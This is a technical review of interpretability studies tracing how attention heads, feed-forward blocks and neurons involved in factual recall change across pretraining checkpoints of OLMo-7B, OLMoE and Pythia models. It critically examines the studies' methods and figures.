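The curves for Pythia-1.4B treat each half of the network as one unit. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) instead traces which attention heads and which whole feed-forward blocks take part in the circuits for the same 160 facts across 40 OLMo-7B checkpoints. It concludes that heads begin in broad roles and specialize later, that the most specialized heads change roles most often, and that feed-forward blocks stay comparatively stable. Its counts do show many more heads taking part as training goes on, but the conclusions about turnover and stability are weaker because they depend on how the study sorts components into roles.

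### The facts and the checkpoints

The facts cover ten relations, with 12 to 20 facts each. Seven relations (113 facts) form a location group, which includes capitals, company headquarters and landmarks but also official languages and athletes' sports. In the other three (47 facts), the answer is a person: a book's author, a film's director or a company's head. Each relation uses one sentence template, as in "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa".

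Hakimi and colleagues used the final model to choose the templates and the facts. They compiled ten templates for each relation and kept the one that worked best. Then they kept only the facts for which the final model gave the right first token a probability above 75% and the runner-up less than 10%. This screens out ambiguous prompts, but it also excludes any fact the model learned and later lost.

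The study used the April 2024 version of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one feed-forward block. The intermediate checkpoints run from 20 to 838 billion tokens, spaced 5,000 steps (about 21 billion tokens) apart, and are followed only by the final model. The paper reports 40 intermediate checkpoints, but its accuracy plot shows 39, with none between 461 and 503 billion tokens.

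Hakimi and colleagues report that the final model was trained on 2.731 trillion tokens, but the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for OLMo 7B April 2024* (2024) gives 2.05 trillion. Perhaps the higher figure belongs to a continuation of the main run that did not lead to the released model. The last gap between checkpoints is about 1.9 trillion tokens by the first count and 1.2 trillion by the second. Either way, it is longer than all the training before it.

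The training stage also changed between the last intermediate checkpoint and the final model. According to the model card, the developers trained the model on two trillion tokens, then switched to a higher-quality selection, including all the Wikipedia text they had, for the last 50 billion. Over the same stretch they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, to zero. Any difference between the two checkpoints could come from the extra training, the new data or the lower rate.

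### Tracing a prediction backwards

Ferrando and Voita (2024) developed the tracing method in *Information Flow Routes*. It starts from the last layer's vector at the position where the model makes its prediction. It scores the incoming stream and each update the layer added to it, keeps the parts that score above a threshold, and repeats the procedure on the vectors those parts came from until it reaches the embeddings. The parts it keeps form the circuit for that prediction.

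The score measures how closely a part resembles the whole. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, then

$$\mathrm{importance}(z_j) = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\right)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Suppose the stream arrives as (4, 0) and a head adds (1, 1), which makes (5, 1), a vector of length 6. The head's update lies at a distance of 4 from the total, so its $p$ is 2. The incoming stream lies at a distance of 2, so its $p$ is 4. The head therefore gets an importance of one third. An update that points against the total gets zero, so the method can miss a head that works by cancelling something in the stream.

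This attribution score estimates a head's share of the final vector, not how far the head raised the score of "Ottawa" over "Toronto". Because the trace starts from a vector, it yields a circuit even at a checkpoint where the model gets the fact wrong. Some of the early circuits for people's names must be circuits for wrong answers.

The method suits a study of many checkpoints. It removes nothing, so a backup component can't hide the importance of the one it would replace, and it is fast. On a task with 50 prompts, it took Ferrando and Voita 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. Hakimi and colleagues judged that patching would take too much compute for 40 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. They could not apply the faster method to Pythia, whose layers compute attention and feed-forward updates in parallel, so there is no matching record for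 the models in the previous section.

One drawback is that the circuits include components with no special connection to the task. Ferrando and Voita tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Their routes contained most of the heads that earlier patching work had found, plus several that were absent from the patching circuit and took part in nearly every prediction. These extra heads disappeared when they subtracted the results for control sentences with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods to compare languages, also notes that information flow routes tend to give larger and more generic circuits. Hakimi and colleagues separated generic components from specialized ones by how widely each took part, without subtracting a control.

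### Sorting heads into roles

They traced a circuit for every token of every sentence, not only for the answer. Each component then gets a score that averages its participation over some token positions and some facts:

$$A_c = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\frac{1}{|T(f)|}\sum_{t \in T(f)} x_{c,f,t}$$

Here $x_{c,f,t}$ is 1 if component $c$ belongs to the circuit for token $t$ in the sentence for fact $f$, and 0 otherwise. $T(f)$ is the set of token positions counted, and $F$ is the set of facts. The four active roles use the same formula with different choices of $T$ and $F$. A head passes a role's test if its score is above 0.1.

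Suppose each word of the Canada sentence and the other capital sentences is one token, and a certain head takes part in the answers for 5 of the 19 capitals and in nothing else.

| Role | Positions that count | Facts averaged | Score of the example head |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | All tokens of the sentence | All 160 | 0.004 |
| Entity | Subject and answer | All 160 | 0.016 |
| Relation-answer | Answer | Those of one relation | 0.26 |
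| Fact-answer | Answer | One | 1 |

The head is active at one of seven positions for each of the five capitals, so its general score is 5 × 1/7 ÷ 160, or 0.004. Among capitals, it takes part in 5 of 19 answers, for a score of 0.26. It passes the relation-answer and fact-answer tests and fails the other two.

Hakimi and colleagues give each head only one role, the first whose test it passes, going from broadest to narrowest: general, entity, relation-answer, fact-answer. The example head is therefore a relation-answer head. Heads that pass no test are inactive.

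If at the next checkpoint the same head takes part in the answer for only one capital, its relation score drops to 1/19, or about 0.05, and it becomes a fact-answer head. With two capitals, its score would be 2/19, just above 0.1, and it would remain a relation-answer head. The two roles can therefore differ by a single fact, and one token in one sentence can move a head into or out of the fact-answer role.

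Some of the heads assigned the broadest role, "general", may also be specialists in recall that work for every relation. A pure extraction head, which would take part in all 160 answers and in nothing else, could still pass the general test. In a seven-token sentence, the answer is one seventh of the positions, or 0.14, which is enough to pass.

### Locations before names

The model learned the location group first. Its accuracy on the first token of the answer reached 0.8 at the 5th checkpoint (104 billion tokens) for locations and at the 14th (293 billion) for people's names. Official languages were the earliest relation to reach 100%, at 83 billion tokens. The correct language for every one of those facts was already among the model's top ten predictions at the first checkpoint, so some of the learning happened before then. From about the 13th checkpoint, the correct name was also usually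 among the top ten, but the model still had to learn to rank it first.

Hakimi and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty, and suggest that more well-known people than well-known places compete for the top rank. Their word counts suggest that frequency is a simpler explanation. The subjects and answers in the location group appear about 92,000 times each on average in the text they searched, compared with about 2,000 for the name group. Books and their authors average only about 530. Merullo and colleagues found that how often a subject and answer appear together predicts how well OLMo-7B handles a relation, so a gap this large could account for much of the delay.

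Frequency is probably not the whole explanation. Sports have the lowest average frequency in the location group, at about 32,000, yet the model learned them quickly. The 12 athletes in the set play only four sports, so a model that guesses among the possible answers will often be right. The 17 companies are led by 17 different people. Frequency and the number of possible answers both vary with the type of relation, and ten relations are too few to separate their effects.

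The circuits for the two groups differed much less than the accuracy did. Hakimi and colleagues describe the differences in head counts and overlaps as marginal and combine the groups for most of their analysis. They found, however, that name relations involved more heads in layers 10 to 18 and more switching there between the relation-answer and fact-answer roles, which they again attribute to complexity. Answer length could have the same effect, because a full name usually takes several tokens and a head is normally assigned the fact-answer role if it appears in the circuit for any of them. Predicting the later tokens of a name may also depend more on completing a word than on recalling who directed the film.

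### More heads take part

The number of heads active in some role rose from 113 of 1,024 (11%) at the first checkpoint to 423 (41%) in the final model.

| Role | Heads at 20 billion tokens | Heads in the final model | Chance of having the same role at the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 0.95 |
| Entity | 0 | 13 | 0.45 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 | 0.72 |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 | 0.48 |
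| Inactive | 911 | 601 | 0.96 |

The entity and inactive counts are calculated by subtraction from the others. The final counts of relation-answer and fact-answer heads are uncertain, because the paper also reports how many heads moved between each pair of roles, and those numbers give 118 and 79 respectively. They match the text's count of general heads but give a slightly higher total of 443. By either set of numbers, the count of active heads roughly quadruples, but it is unclear which of the two specialized roles ends up with more heads.

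The number of active heads grew fastest early on. Based on the published movements, the model had about 254 active heads at the 10th checkpoint, 342 at the 20th and 388 at the last intermediate one, so new heads kept joining after the model was getting most of the answers right. The share of general heads among the active ones fell from 83% at the start to 55% at the end, which is the basis for the claim that specialization comes later. The number of general heads still more than doubled over that period.

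Most of the early general heads seem to have kept their role or returned to it. Hakimi and colleagues report in a conference poster that the set overlap between each checkpoint's general heads and the final model's rises from about 0.3 to about 0.8. Because the number of general heads grew from 94 to 233, the first overlap could be at most 0.40. An overlap of 0.3 means that about 75 of the original 94 heads are also general in the final model. Most of the difference between the two sets therefore comes from added heads rather than replaced ones.

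Recall spreads over more of the network in the sense that more components take part in it. The study did not measure how concentrated recall is or how much damage removing heads causes, so whether recall becomes "more distributed" in those two senses is unknown.

It is also unclear how much of the growth is specific to facts. The general score covers every token, including "the" and "city" in the Canada sentence, so it could rise because the model uses more heads for any English sentence. Tracing ordinary sentences at the same checkpoints would have tested this. The growth in relation-answer and fact-answer heads, from 19 to 177 according to the paper's text, is more closely tied to recall. But a head needs to appear in the circuit for only one answer to count as a fact-answer head, and a head that becomes slightly more active everywhere will eventually do so.

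### Heads that change roles

The last column of the table comes from a Markov model, which assumes that a head's next role depends only on its present one. For each pair of roles, Hakimi and colleagues counted how often heads went from one to the other between neighbouring checkpoints, then divided by all the transitions out of the starting role. General and inactive heads nearly always kept their roles. A fact-answer head had a 48% chance of keeping its role, a 29% chance of becoming inactive and a 21% chance of becoming a relation-answer head. A relation-answer head had an 11% chance of becoming a general head and a 10% chance of becoming a fact-answer head.

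Individual heads tended to move from narrow roles to broader ones, but the number of specialized heads still grew, largely because inactive heads became specialized. There were several hundred inactive heads, so their number mattered even though only 3% of them became fact-answer heads at any one step.

Most switching took place in the lower and upper layers. Layers 10 to 18 switched least, which Hakimi and colleagues interpret as stability. The count could also be low because heads in these layers were inactive at every checkpoint and so never switched.

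The fact-answer heads of the final model have an overlap of only 0.2 with those of "the checkpoint just before the final model". That checkpoint is at 838 billion tokens, so the comparison spans both the long last gap between checkpoints and the change of training data. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence of how fast heads were changing at the end of training.

In the published movement data, 28 of the 72 fact-answer heads at 838 billion tokens had the same role in the final model. Another 18 had become relation-answer heads, 5 had moved to the general or entity role, and 21 were inactive. About 70% of the original group was therefore still taking part in circuits, and many of the heads that left the fact-answer role had begun to take part more widely. Of all 388 heads active at that checkpoint, 361 (93%) were still active at the end.

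The Markov model also overstates lasting change. If a head's past made no difference, repeating the published probabilities over the whole series would leave a little under half of the first 94 general heads in that role, but the overlap implies four fifths. Either heads that leave the general role return more often than the model predicts, or a core of heads never leaves.

### The stability of feed-forward blocks

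Hakimi and colleagues ran the same tests on the feed-forward blocks, with a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.1. A higher threshold makes sense because the tracing method divides each layer's attention into 32 heads but leaves its feed-forward block whole, so the block has a larger share of the stream. All 32 blocks remained active throughout. Most were general, but many became relation-answer blocks around the 7th and 8th checkpoints, as accuracy passed 80%. From one checkpoint to the next, general blocks stayed general 93% of the time, and relation-answer blocks kept their role 87% of the time.

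The paper describes the blocks as a steady backbone on which the more changeable heads depend, but on average each block switched roles slightly more often than each head, 3.9 times compared with 3.4. Blocks switched less in total, 124 times compared with about 3,460, because there are 32 times as many heads. Between the last two checkpoints compared, 13 of the 32 blocks (41%) changed roles, while 19% of heads did. The paper also states that blocks from the middle layers upwards hardly switch, yet its layer-by-layer counts place at least 50 of the 124 block switches in the upper half of the network.

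The switching figures don't show a contrast between changeable heads and stable blocks. That contrast comes mainly from the blocks never becoming inactive, which is expected of such large units. The figures don't establish that the blocks are unstable either. With a threshold of 0.9, a block that takes part in 91% of predictions at one checkpoint and 89% at the next can change roles without any important change in what it does.

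Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that the high threshold may exaggerate how general the blocks are, and that larger units are more likely to count as general. Each block in this model contains about 11,000 neurons. Detecting turnover among them requires neuron-level measurements, which exist for the same model family.

### Relocation or noise

Between the 20th checkpoint and the last intermediate one, heads changed roles 2,067 times, or about 100 times per interval of 21 billion tokens. Over the same period, the number of fact-answer heads fell by 4 and the number of relation-answer heads rose by 13. The gap between the last intermediate checkpoint, at 838 billion tokens, and the final one is roughly 60 to 90 times as long as an ordinary interval, yet only 195 heads had a different role by the end. Unless turnover slowed sharply during that gap, most of the changes between neighbouring checkpoints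 must have been temporary.

This could happen in two ways. The weights may have been fluctuating enough that a head's contribution to a fact appeared and disappeared. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024) reports that the learning rate was still high when the first stage ended, and large adjustments to the weights could have this effect. Or the contributions may have barely changed while the scores drifted across a threshold. Hakimi and colleagues found that moving the threshold within a reasonable range left the overall trends the same. That supports the growth in active heads, but it doesn't show whether individual switches were real, because some heads will lie close to any threshold.

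The study has no ablation test to show whether a head's role really changed when its label did. Such a test would remove a head at the checkpoint where it counts as a fact-answer head, and again at the next one, where it counts as inactive. If the removal damages the answer "Ottawa" only at the first checkpoint, the circuit has changed. The study also follows a single training run, so it can't show whether another run of the same model would begin with general heads or quadruple its number of active heads.

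The simplest missing check is to repeat the measurement at one checkpoint with a different template. Hakimi and colleagues used one template per relation throughout, so the study doesn't show how far a head's role depends on the wording. Without this check, the overlap of 0.2 for fact-answer heads can't count as evidence of relocation. They already had nine unused templates for each relation, and the whole analysis took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, so repeating it with a second set would have taken about another day.

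## Which neurons carry facts in dense and mixture-of-experts models

In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for turnover inside blocks and heads by scoring individual neurons at checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a dense model, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The highest-scoring neurons in OLMo-7B mostly change from one checkpoint to the next, while far more of those in OLMoE stay the same. The evidence that OLMo-7B becomes less stable as training goes on is much weaker than the evidence for this difference between the models. Most of the relations tested are not factual.

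### Scoring a single neuron

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) had already estimated how much each feed-forward neuron contributes to a fact, but its method has to run the network many times for each prompt. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, devised a cheaper score, which Wang and colleagues adopted. It is the rise in the log-probability of the answer $w$ when the neuron's output joins the residual stream:

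$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid x + m v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the stream before the update, $v$ is the neuron's fixed direction and $m$ is how strongly the neuron is active. Both probabilities come from applying the output matrix at the neuron's own layer.

In an example from Yu and Ananiadou, a vocabulary of four tokens has scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the last token a probability of 0.64. A neuron that adds 1, 1, 1 and 3 to these scores raises the probability to 0.93, so its importance is log(0.93/0.64), or 0.37. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 lowers the probability to 0.53, so its importance is about −0.19, even though it adds 1 to the last token's score. A neuron's importance therefore depends on how much it raises the answer's score relative to the scores of the other tokens.

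Yu and Ananiadou compared this score with seven others. For each score and prompt, they zeroed the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons. Their own score produced the largest drop in Llama-7B's average probability of the right answer, from 21.5% to 9.2%. They then zeroed 300 neurons per prompt, 200 in attention heads and 100 in feed-forward blocks. This cut the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, by 96.9%. Zeroing 300 random neurons cut it by about 0.2%.

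However, the score favours neurons that push directly towards the answer, so the ones it selected in Llama-7B were in layers 17 to 31, the upper half of the network. Yu and Ananiadou needed a different score to find the shallower neurons that activate them. Zeroing 1,000 of these shallower neurons lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 87%. Subject enrichment happens largely in early feed-forward blocks, so Wang and colleagues' results mostly concern the later steps of recall and can't show whether the neurons that load attributes at "Canada" change during training.

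For OLMoE, the score needs one more factor. A router in each layer gives every token a set of weights over 64 experts, and only the eight experts with the highest weights process it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore multiplied each neuron's output by the weight $g$ of its expert:

$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid x + g\,m\,v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

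A neuron scores zero when the router doesn't select its expert. Its score can also rise or fall between checkpoints because the router has changed, even if the neuron's own weights have not.

Wang and colleagues also scored attention neurons, which correspond to the 128 columns of each head's output matrix. The two models differ greatly in how many neurons they have:

| | OLMo-7B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
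| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 352,256 | 1,048,576 |
| Feed-forward neurons active for one token | 352,256 | 131,072 |
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 256 |
| Attention neurons | 131,072 | 32,768 |
| Length of training | 2.5 trillion tokens | 5.0 trillion tokens |

The test set has 906 examples from 12 relations. Wang and colleagues label only two of the relations as factual, a country's capital and its language. The others include a word's last letter, its antonym, the colour inside a fruit and the gender people associate with an occupation. They don't report overlap by relation, so a neuron may be in the top group because of its role in spelling or word meaning.

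### Turnover in the top 1%

At each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons by absolute score, kept the top 1%, and computed the set overlap with the top 1% at the next checkpoint. Because the ranking uses absolute values, the top 1% can include neurons that push strongly against the answer. The last column of this table converts the final overlap into the share of neurons that two sets of equal size have in common.

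| Neurons | Early peak | At 200,000 steps | Last value | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, feed-forward | 10.2% | not stated | 4.9% | 9% |
| OLMoE, feed-forward | 27% | 17.1% | 44.2% | 61% |
| OLMo-7B, attention | 24.6% | not stated | 15.1% | 26% |
| OLMoE, attention | 44.9% | 33.4% | 57.7% | 73% |

The early peaks occur at step 70,000, except for OLMoE's attention neurons, which peak at step 100,000. The last values are from step 600,000 for OLMo-7B and step 1.2 million for OLMoE.

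Even the lowest overlap, 4.9%, is about ten times that of random sets, so OLMo-7B keeps more of its top neurons each time than chance would predict. Still, nine in ten are new, which is far more turnover than researchers have found among whole attention heads in this model family.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the fall after 70,000 steps that OLMo-7B never develops a lasting core. But the average feed-forward overlap falls only from 6.3% between steps 10,000 and 70,000 to 6.1% between steps 100,000 and 600,000. The checkpoints also seem to get further apart. The early ones they mention are 20,000 steps apart (10,000, 30,000, 50,000 and 70,000), while they treat 100,000 and 200,000 as consecutive. At 4.2 million tokens per step, the gap grows from about 84 billion tokens to 420 billion, which gives neurons more time to change.

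As a rough calculation, suppose that the late checkpoints are all 100,000 steps apart and that the top group loses members at a steady rate. To keep 9% of its members over 100,000 steps, the group would have to keep about 62% over 20,000. At the early peak it kept only 19% over 20,000 steps. On this assumption, turnover per token slowed considerably, even though the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell. The assumption may be wrong. If most of the mismatch is measurement noise, the overlap would be low whatever the gap, and it would be a poor measure of the rate of change.

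The same problem affects the pattern Wang and colleagues describe in OLMoE, where the overlap rises, dips and rises again. They interpret the dip at 200,000 steps as a phase in which the model refines which neurons it uses. But the spacing between the compared checkpoints jumps from 30,000 to 100,000 steps at the same point, which would lower the overlap anyway. They also find that OLMoE's attention neurons overlap less between 100,000 and 300,000 steps (26.7%) than between 100,000 and 200,000 (33.4%), as would be expected from the longer gap.

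OLMoE's later rise is more convincing because wider spacing tends to lower the overlap. But its final value comes after twice as many tokens as OLMo-7B was trained on, so the fairest comparison uses the range that both runs cover. Between 100,000 and 600,000 steps, the average feed-forward overlap is 25.3% in OLMoE and 6.1% in OLMo-7B.

Wang and colleagues do not report splitting the 906 examples in half and comparing the two rankings at one checkpoint, which would have measured the noise. Small changes near the 1% cutoff can also look like turnover, as they can near the role thresholds for heads.

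High overlap doesn't establish that the same neurons hold the same facts either. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the method of *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* on 20 prompts in one layer. Eight neurons ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, so those neurons weren't supplying the answer. The test was small and used a different score from Yu and Ananiadou's, and removing the neurons their score selects does damage recall. But general-purpose neurons would probably persist between checkpoints, and they could account for part of OLMoE's stable group.

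### Is routing the reason for OLMoE's stability?

In OLMoE, the router determines which neurons can score, and its choices settle early in training. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, compared the eight experts that the router selects for a token during training with the eight it selects at the end. After 1% of training, up to about 60% matched, compared with 12.5% by chance. By 40% of training, about 80% matched. *FLAME-MoE* (2025), which presents another open series of mixture-of-experts models, found more than 70% agreement in most layers by the midpoint of training.

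Stable routing raises the overlap expected by chance. One token activates an eighth of OLMoE's feed-forward neurons, so the top 1% of all neurons could make up as much as 8% of the active ones. If every prompt used the same experts and the neurons' ranking within them changed completely at random, the expected overlap would be about 4% instead of 0.5%. That is close to OLMo-7B's final figure but far below OLMoE's 44.2%. A few heavily used experts could raise the chance overlap further. Li and colleagues found that one expert in OLMoE's layer 13 was among the five most important for capitals, languages and birthplaces alike.

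OLMoE's overlap is also much higher among attention neurons. Every token passes through all the attention heads, so this suggests that the selection of experts isn't the whole explanation. Routing could still have an indirect effect if stable experts give the heads steadier input.

The models also differ in more than their feed-forward layers. OLMoE has half as many layers, was trained on a different mix of text with more code and mathematics, and used several different training settings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the data difference and mention controlling for it where applicable, but report no analysis that does so. Each model comes from a single training run. Muennighoff and colleagues ran controlled comparisons of dense and mixture-of-experts models while designing OLMoE. Scoring the neurons of such a pair would be a better test of the architecture.

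Wang and colleagues also measured how concentrated the gains in importance are. A neuron's gain is the increase in its absolute score since the previous checkpoint, or zero if the score fell. They added up the gains of the 1% of neurons that gained most and divided by the gains of all neurons:

$$R_t = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top 1\% of gainers}} \max(0, |I_{i,t}| - |I_{i,t-1}|)}{\sum_{i} \max(0, |I_{i,t}| - |I_{i,t-1}|)}$$

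For feed-forward neurons, $R_t$ averages 48.9% in OLMoE and 26.4% in OLMo-7B. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that training keeps reinforcing the same small group of neurons in OLMoE. But they choose the top gainers afresh at every checkpoint, so $R_t$ could be high even if different neurons gained each time. Only the overlap between top gainers at different checkpoints is evidence of whether the group stays the same. The comparison also favours OLMoE because 1% of all its neurons can be 8% of those in use.

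### Layer profiles and whole blocks

Wang and colleagues also compared whole layers, correlating the layers' importance scores between every pair of checkpoints. For feed-forward layers up to step 600,000, the average correlation was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.54 in OLMo-7B. For attention layers, it was 0.97 and 0.49. The relative importance of OLMoE's layers was therefore nearly fixed by the first checkpoints, while that of OLMo-7B's layers kept changing.

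An unusual checkpoint early in training may partly explain the low figure for OLMo-7B, because it lowers every correlation that includes it. The model's average feed-forward importance dropped to 0.064 at 30,000 steps before climbing unevenly to 0.270 at 600,000. Wang and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each layer's importance over training by the absolute value of its mean. The average ratio for feed-forward layers was 5.01 in OLMo-7B and 0.37 in OLMoE. A ratio as large as 5.01 requires a mean close to zero, which can happen when a layer sometimes helps the answer and sometimes hurts it, and a few such layers could dominate the average.

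These results are compatible with Hakimi and colleagues' finding that every feed-forward block of OLMo-7B stays active, because their method measures a block's share of the residual stream, not its support for a particular answer. A block can contribute to nearly every token while its share of the support for "Ottawa" rises or falls and that support comes from different neurons within the block. The studies also probably used different training runs, since the April 2024 version of OLMo-7B has a different token count.

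A cross-checkpoint ablation would show whether the turnover inside blocks is real. The experimenter would take the model at step 600,000, remove the neurons that ranked highest at step 500,000, and compare the damage with that from removing the current top neurons or a random 1%. If removing the old group still caused most of the damage that removing the current group does, the ranking would have changed more than the circuit.

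The trend in attention is harder to reconcile with earlier evidence. Upper attention layers in Pythia-1.4B contributed more to correct answers late in training, whereas in OLMo-7B the average importance of attention fell steadily as that of the feed-forward layers rose. Wang and colleagues' average covers all layers and mostly non-factual relations, so it could hide a late rise in the importance of the heads that extract facts.

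### Removing the most important parts

Wang and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring components and measured how often the right answer was still among the model's top ten predictions. The losses appear to be averages over checkpoints:

| Removed | Loss in OLMo-7B | Loss in OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Top attention head | 16.5% | 0.06% |
| Top ten attention heads | 50.4% | 9.4% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 96.2% | 35.5% |

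OLMoE lost less than OLMo-7B when ten heads were removed, even though ten heads are about 4% of all the heads in OLMoE and only 1% in OLMo-7B. Removing ten heads also became less harmful to OLMoE as training went on, while the effect on OLMo-7B remained large and erratic, with no clear trend. Wang and colleagues suggest that OLMo-7B's heads become redundant as their average importance declines, but if they did, removing ten of them should have become less harmful.

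OLMo-7B loses nearly all of its factual recall when 1% of its feed-forward neurons, about 3,500, are removed. This is less surprising given that Yu and Ananiadou nearly eliminated correct recall in Llama-7B, a dense model of the same depth, by removing only 300 neurons chosen for each prompt. Wang and colleagues report no random removals for comparison. Removing the top ten heads in Llama-7B lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 32.8%, so OLMo-7B may also depend somewhat more on its top heads than other dense models do.

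The experimenters attribute OLMoE's smaller losses to knowledge being spread over more components. Another possibility is that each kind of prompt relies on its own experts. In that case, the top 1% of neurons selected across all relations together would include only some of the neurons that matter for any one relation, and OLMoE would look robust because the experimenters missed the rest.

Li and colleagues chose which experts to block separately for each relation. They found the 100 most important neurons for a relation, identified the experts that contained most of them, and blocked up to ten. Ten experts hold 10,240 neurons, almost exactly 1% of OLMoE's total. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 1.0 to 0.76 for capitals (a 24% loss), from 0.96 to 0.68 for languages (29%) and from 0.76 to 0.41 for the colours inside fruit (46%). Although accuracy was measured differently, these losses are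 of the same order as Wang and colleagues' 35.5% and well short of a collapse. So choosing experts for a single relation doesn't make OLMoE as fragile as OLMo-7B. However, the router can send a token to another expert when one is blocked, whereas nothing automatically replaces a zeroed neuron in a dense model.

Li and colleagues nevertheless describe OLMoE as fragile, while the later paper, which several of them also worked on, calls it robust. They compared OLMoE with Qwen1.5-MoE, which has more layers and a shared expert that processes every token. Their abstract cites a 76% drop for OLMoE, but the only matching figure in their results is a fall to 0.76 for capitals, which is a 24% drop. Qwen1.5-MoE lost more on capitals, falling from 0.71 to 0.40, and almost nothing on languages. Whether OLMoE counts as robust therefore depends on which model it is compared with and which relation is tested.

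Gains in importance are more concentrated in OLMoE than in OLMo-7B, yet removing OLMoE's top components does less harm. The removal test indicates that recall in OLMoE spreads out during training, at least across heads. It shows no such trend in OLMo-7B, even though the number of heads in that model's recall circuits roughly quadruples.

### Do models use fewer neurons as training goes on?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, report what looks like the opposite of spreading. They treated each feed-forward neuron as a memory and measured how evenly a model uses its memories. At each checkpoint they averaged the absolute activation of every neuron over the tokens of about 2,000 training texts. Dividing these averages by their total within the layer gives each neuron a share $p_i$, and the layer's entropy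 is

$$H_l = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons in the layer. Entropy is highest, at $\log m$, when all neurons are equally active, and it falls as activity concentrates on fewer of them. Kim and colleagues add up the layers and call the total knowledge entropy.

The entropy fell throughout training in every layer of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, and most in the last one. It also fell in Pythia-1.4B. The trend held for web text and medical abstracts as well as for the training data, but it was small. In OLMo-1B, the entropy stayed between 143.3 and 143.9, and the maximum for the model's 16 layers of 8,192 neurons is about 144.2. The decline is equivalent to the average layer going from about 8,050 equally active neurons to no fewer than 7,750, a drop of at most 4%.

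Knowledge entropy is computed from an average over tokens, so it also doesn't show how many neurons each token uses. Suppose 100 tokens each activate a single, different neuron. Averaged over the tokens, all 100 neurons are equally active and the entropy is at its maximum, although each token uses only one. The number of neurons a model uses to recall each fact could therefore change while knowledge entropy stayed the same.

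The decline therefore doesn't contradict the growth in the number of heads. More heads can join recall circuits while the model uses the neurons in each block slightly less evenly on ordinary text. A researcher could test whether a fact comes to depend on more neurons by finding, at each checkpoint, the fewest neurons that account for, say, 80% of the positive importance for that fact.

Kim and colleagues mainly studied why later checkpoints learn less easily. Training on a token changes each neuron's output direction in proportion to the neuron's activation. The most active neurons therefore change most, and new knowledge may overwrite what they already store. If this happens during pretraining, it would be one reason neurons stop contributing to the recall of a fact.

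To test the idea, they continued training four OLMo-1B checkpoints on medical abstracts mixed with passages about invented entities. They measured learning as the relative improvement in the log-probability of answers about those entities, and forgetting as the relative drop in performance on six standard benchmarks. Learning fell from 25.2% for the checkpoint at step 118,000 to 18.8% for the last checkpoint, at step 738,000, while forgetting rose from 10.5% to 19.5%. Knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting.

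Quantities that all change steadily with training can easily correlate that strongly. The decline in learning also depended on the learning rate. When Kim and colleagues used a quarter of their usual rate, the last checkpoint learned slightly better than the first (22.6% compared with 21.6%), although it still forgot more. Entropy before the extra training was the same at both learning rates, so low entropy alone doesn't prevent a model from learning new facts.

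They also scaled up the input weights of the less active half of the neurons in the final checkpoint. With a large enough increase, the model learned more and forgot less, but it still did worse than an unmodified checkpoint from the middle of training with similar entropy. The same change tended to harm performance in earlier checkpoints.

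## Finer records of change in abilities other than factual recall

The evidence on fact neurons in OLMo-7B doesn't show how much of their turnover comes from measurement noise, or how much comes from the growing distance between checkpoints. Researchers studying other abilities, such as making a verb agree with its subject or continuing a line of Python, have dealt with both problems by comparing checkpoints that are closer together, repeating the measurement on equivalent prompts, or following several models at once. Because none of these studies measures factual recall, they can show what kinds of change occur during pretraining, but not whether recall of a fact such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa) changes in the same way.

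### One role, several heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at all 154 checkpoints. The four tasks were simple enough for even small models to learn. A model had to end "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", complete a war's dates with an end year later than the start year, choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, and choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Only the last task resembles factual recall, since the model has to know the gender usually associated with the name, which the prompt doesn't state.

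The heads behind these abilities appeared at similar token counts in models of different sizes. Most models had induction heads soon after training on 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the prompt, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the names task. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On the names task, the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

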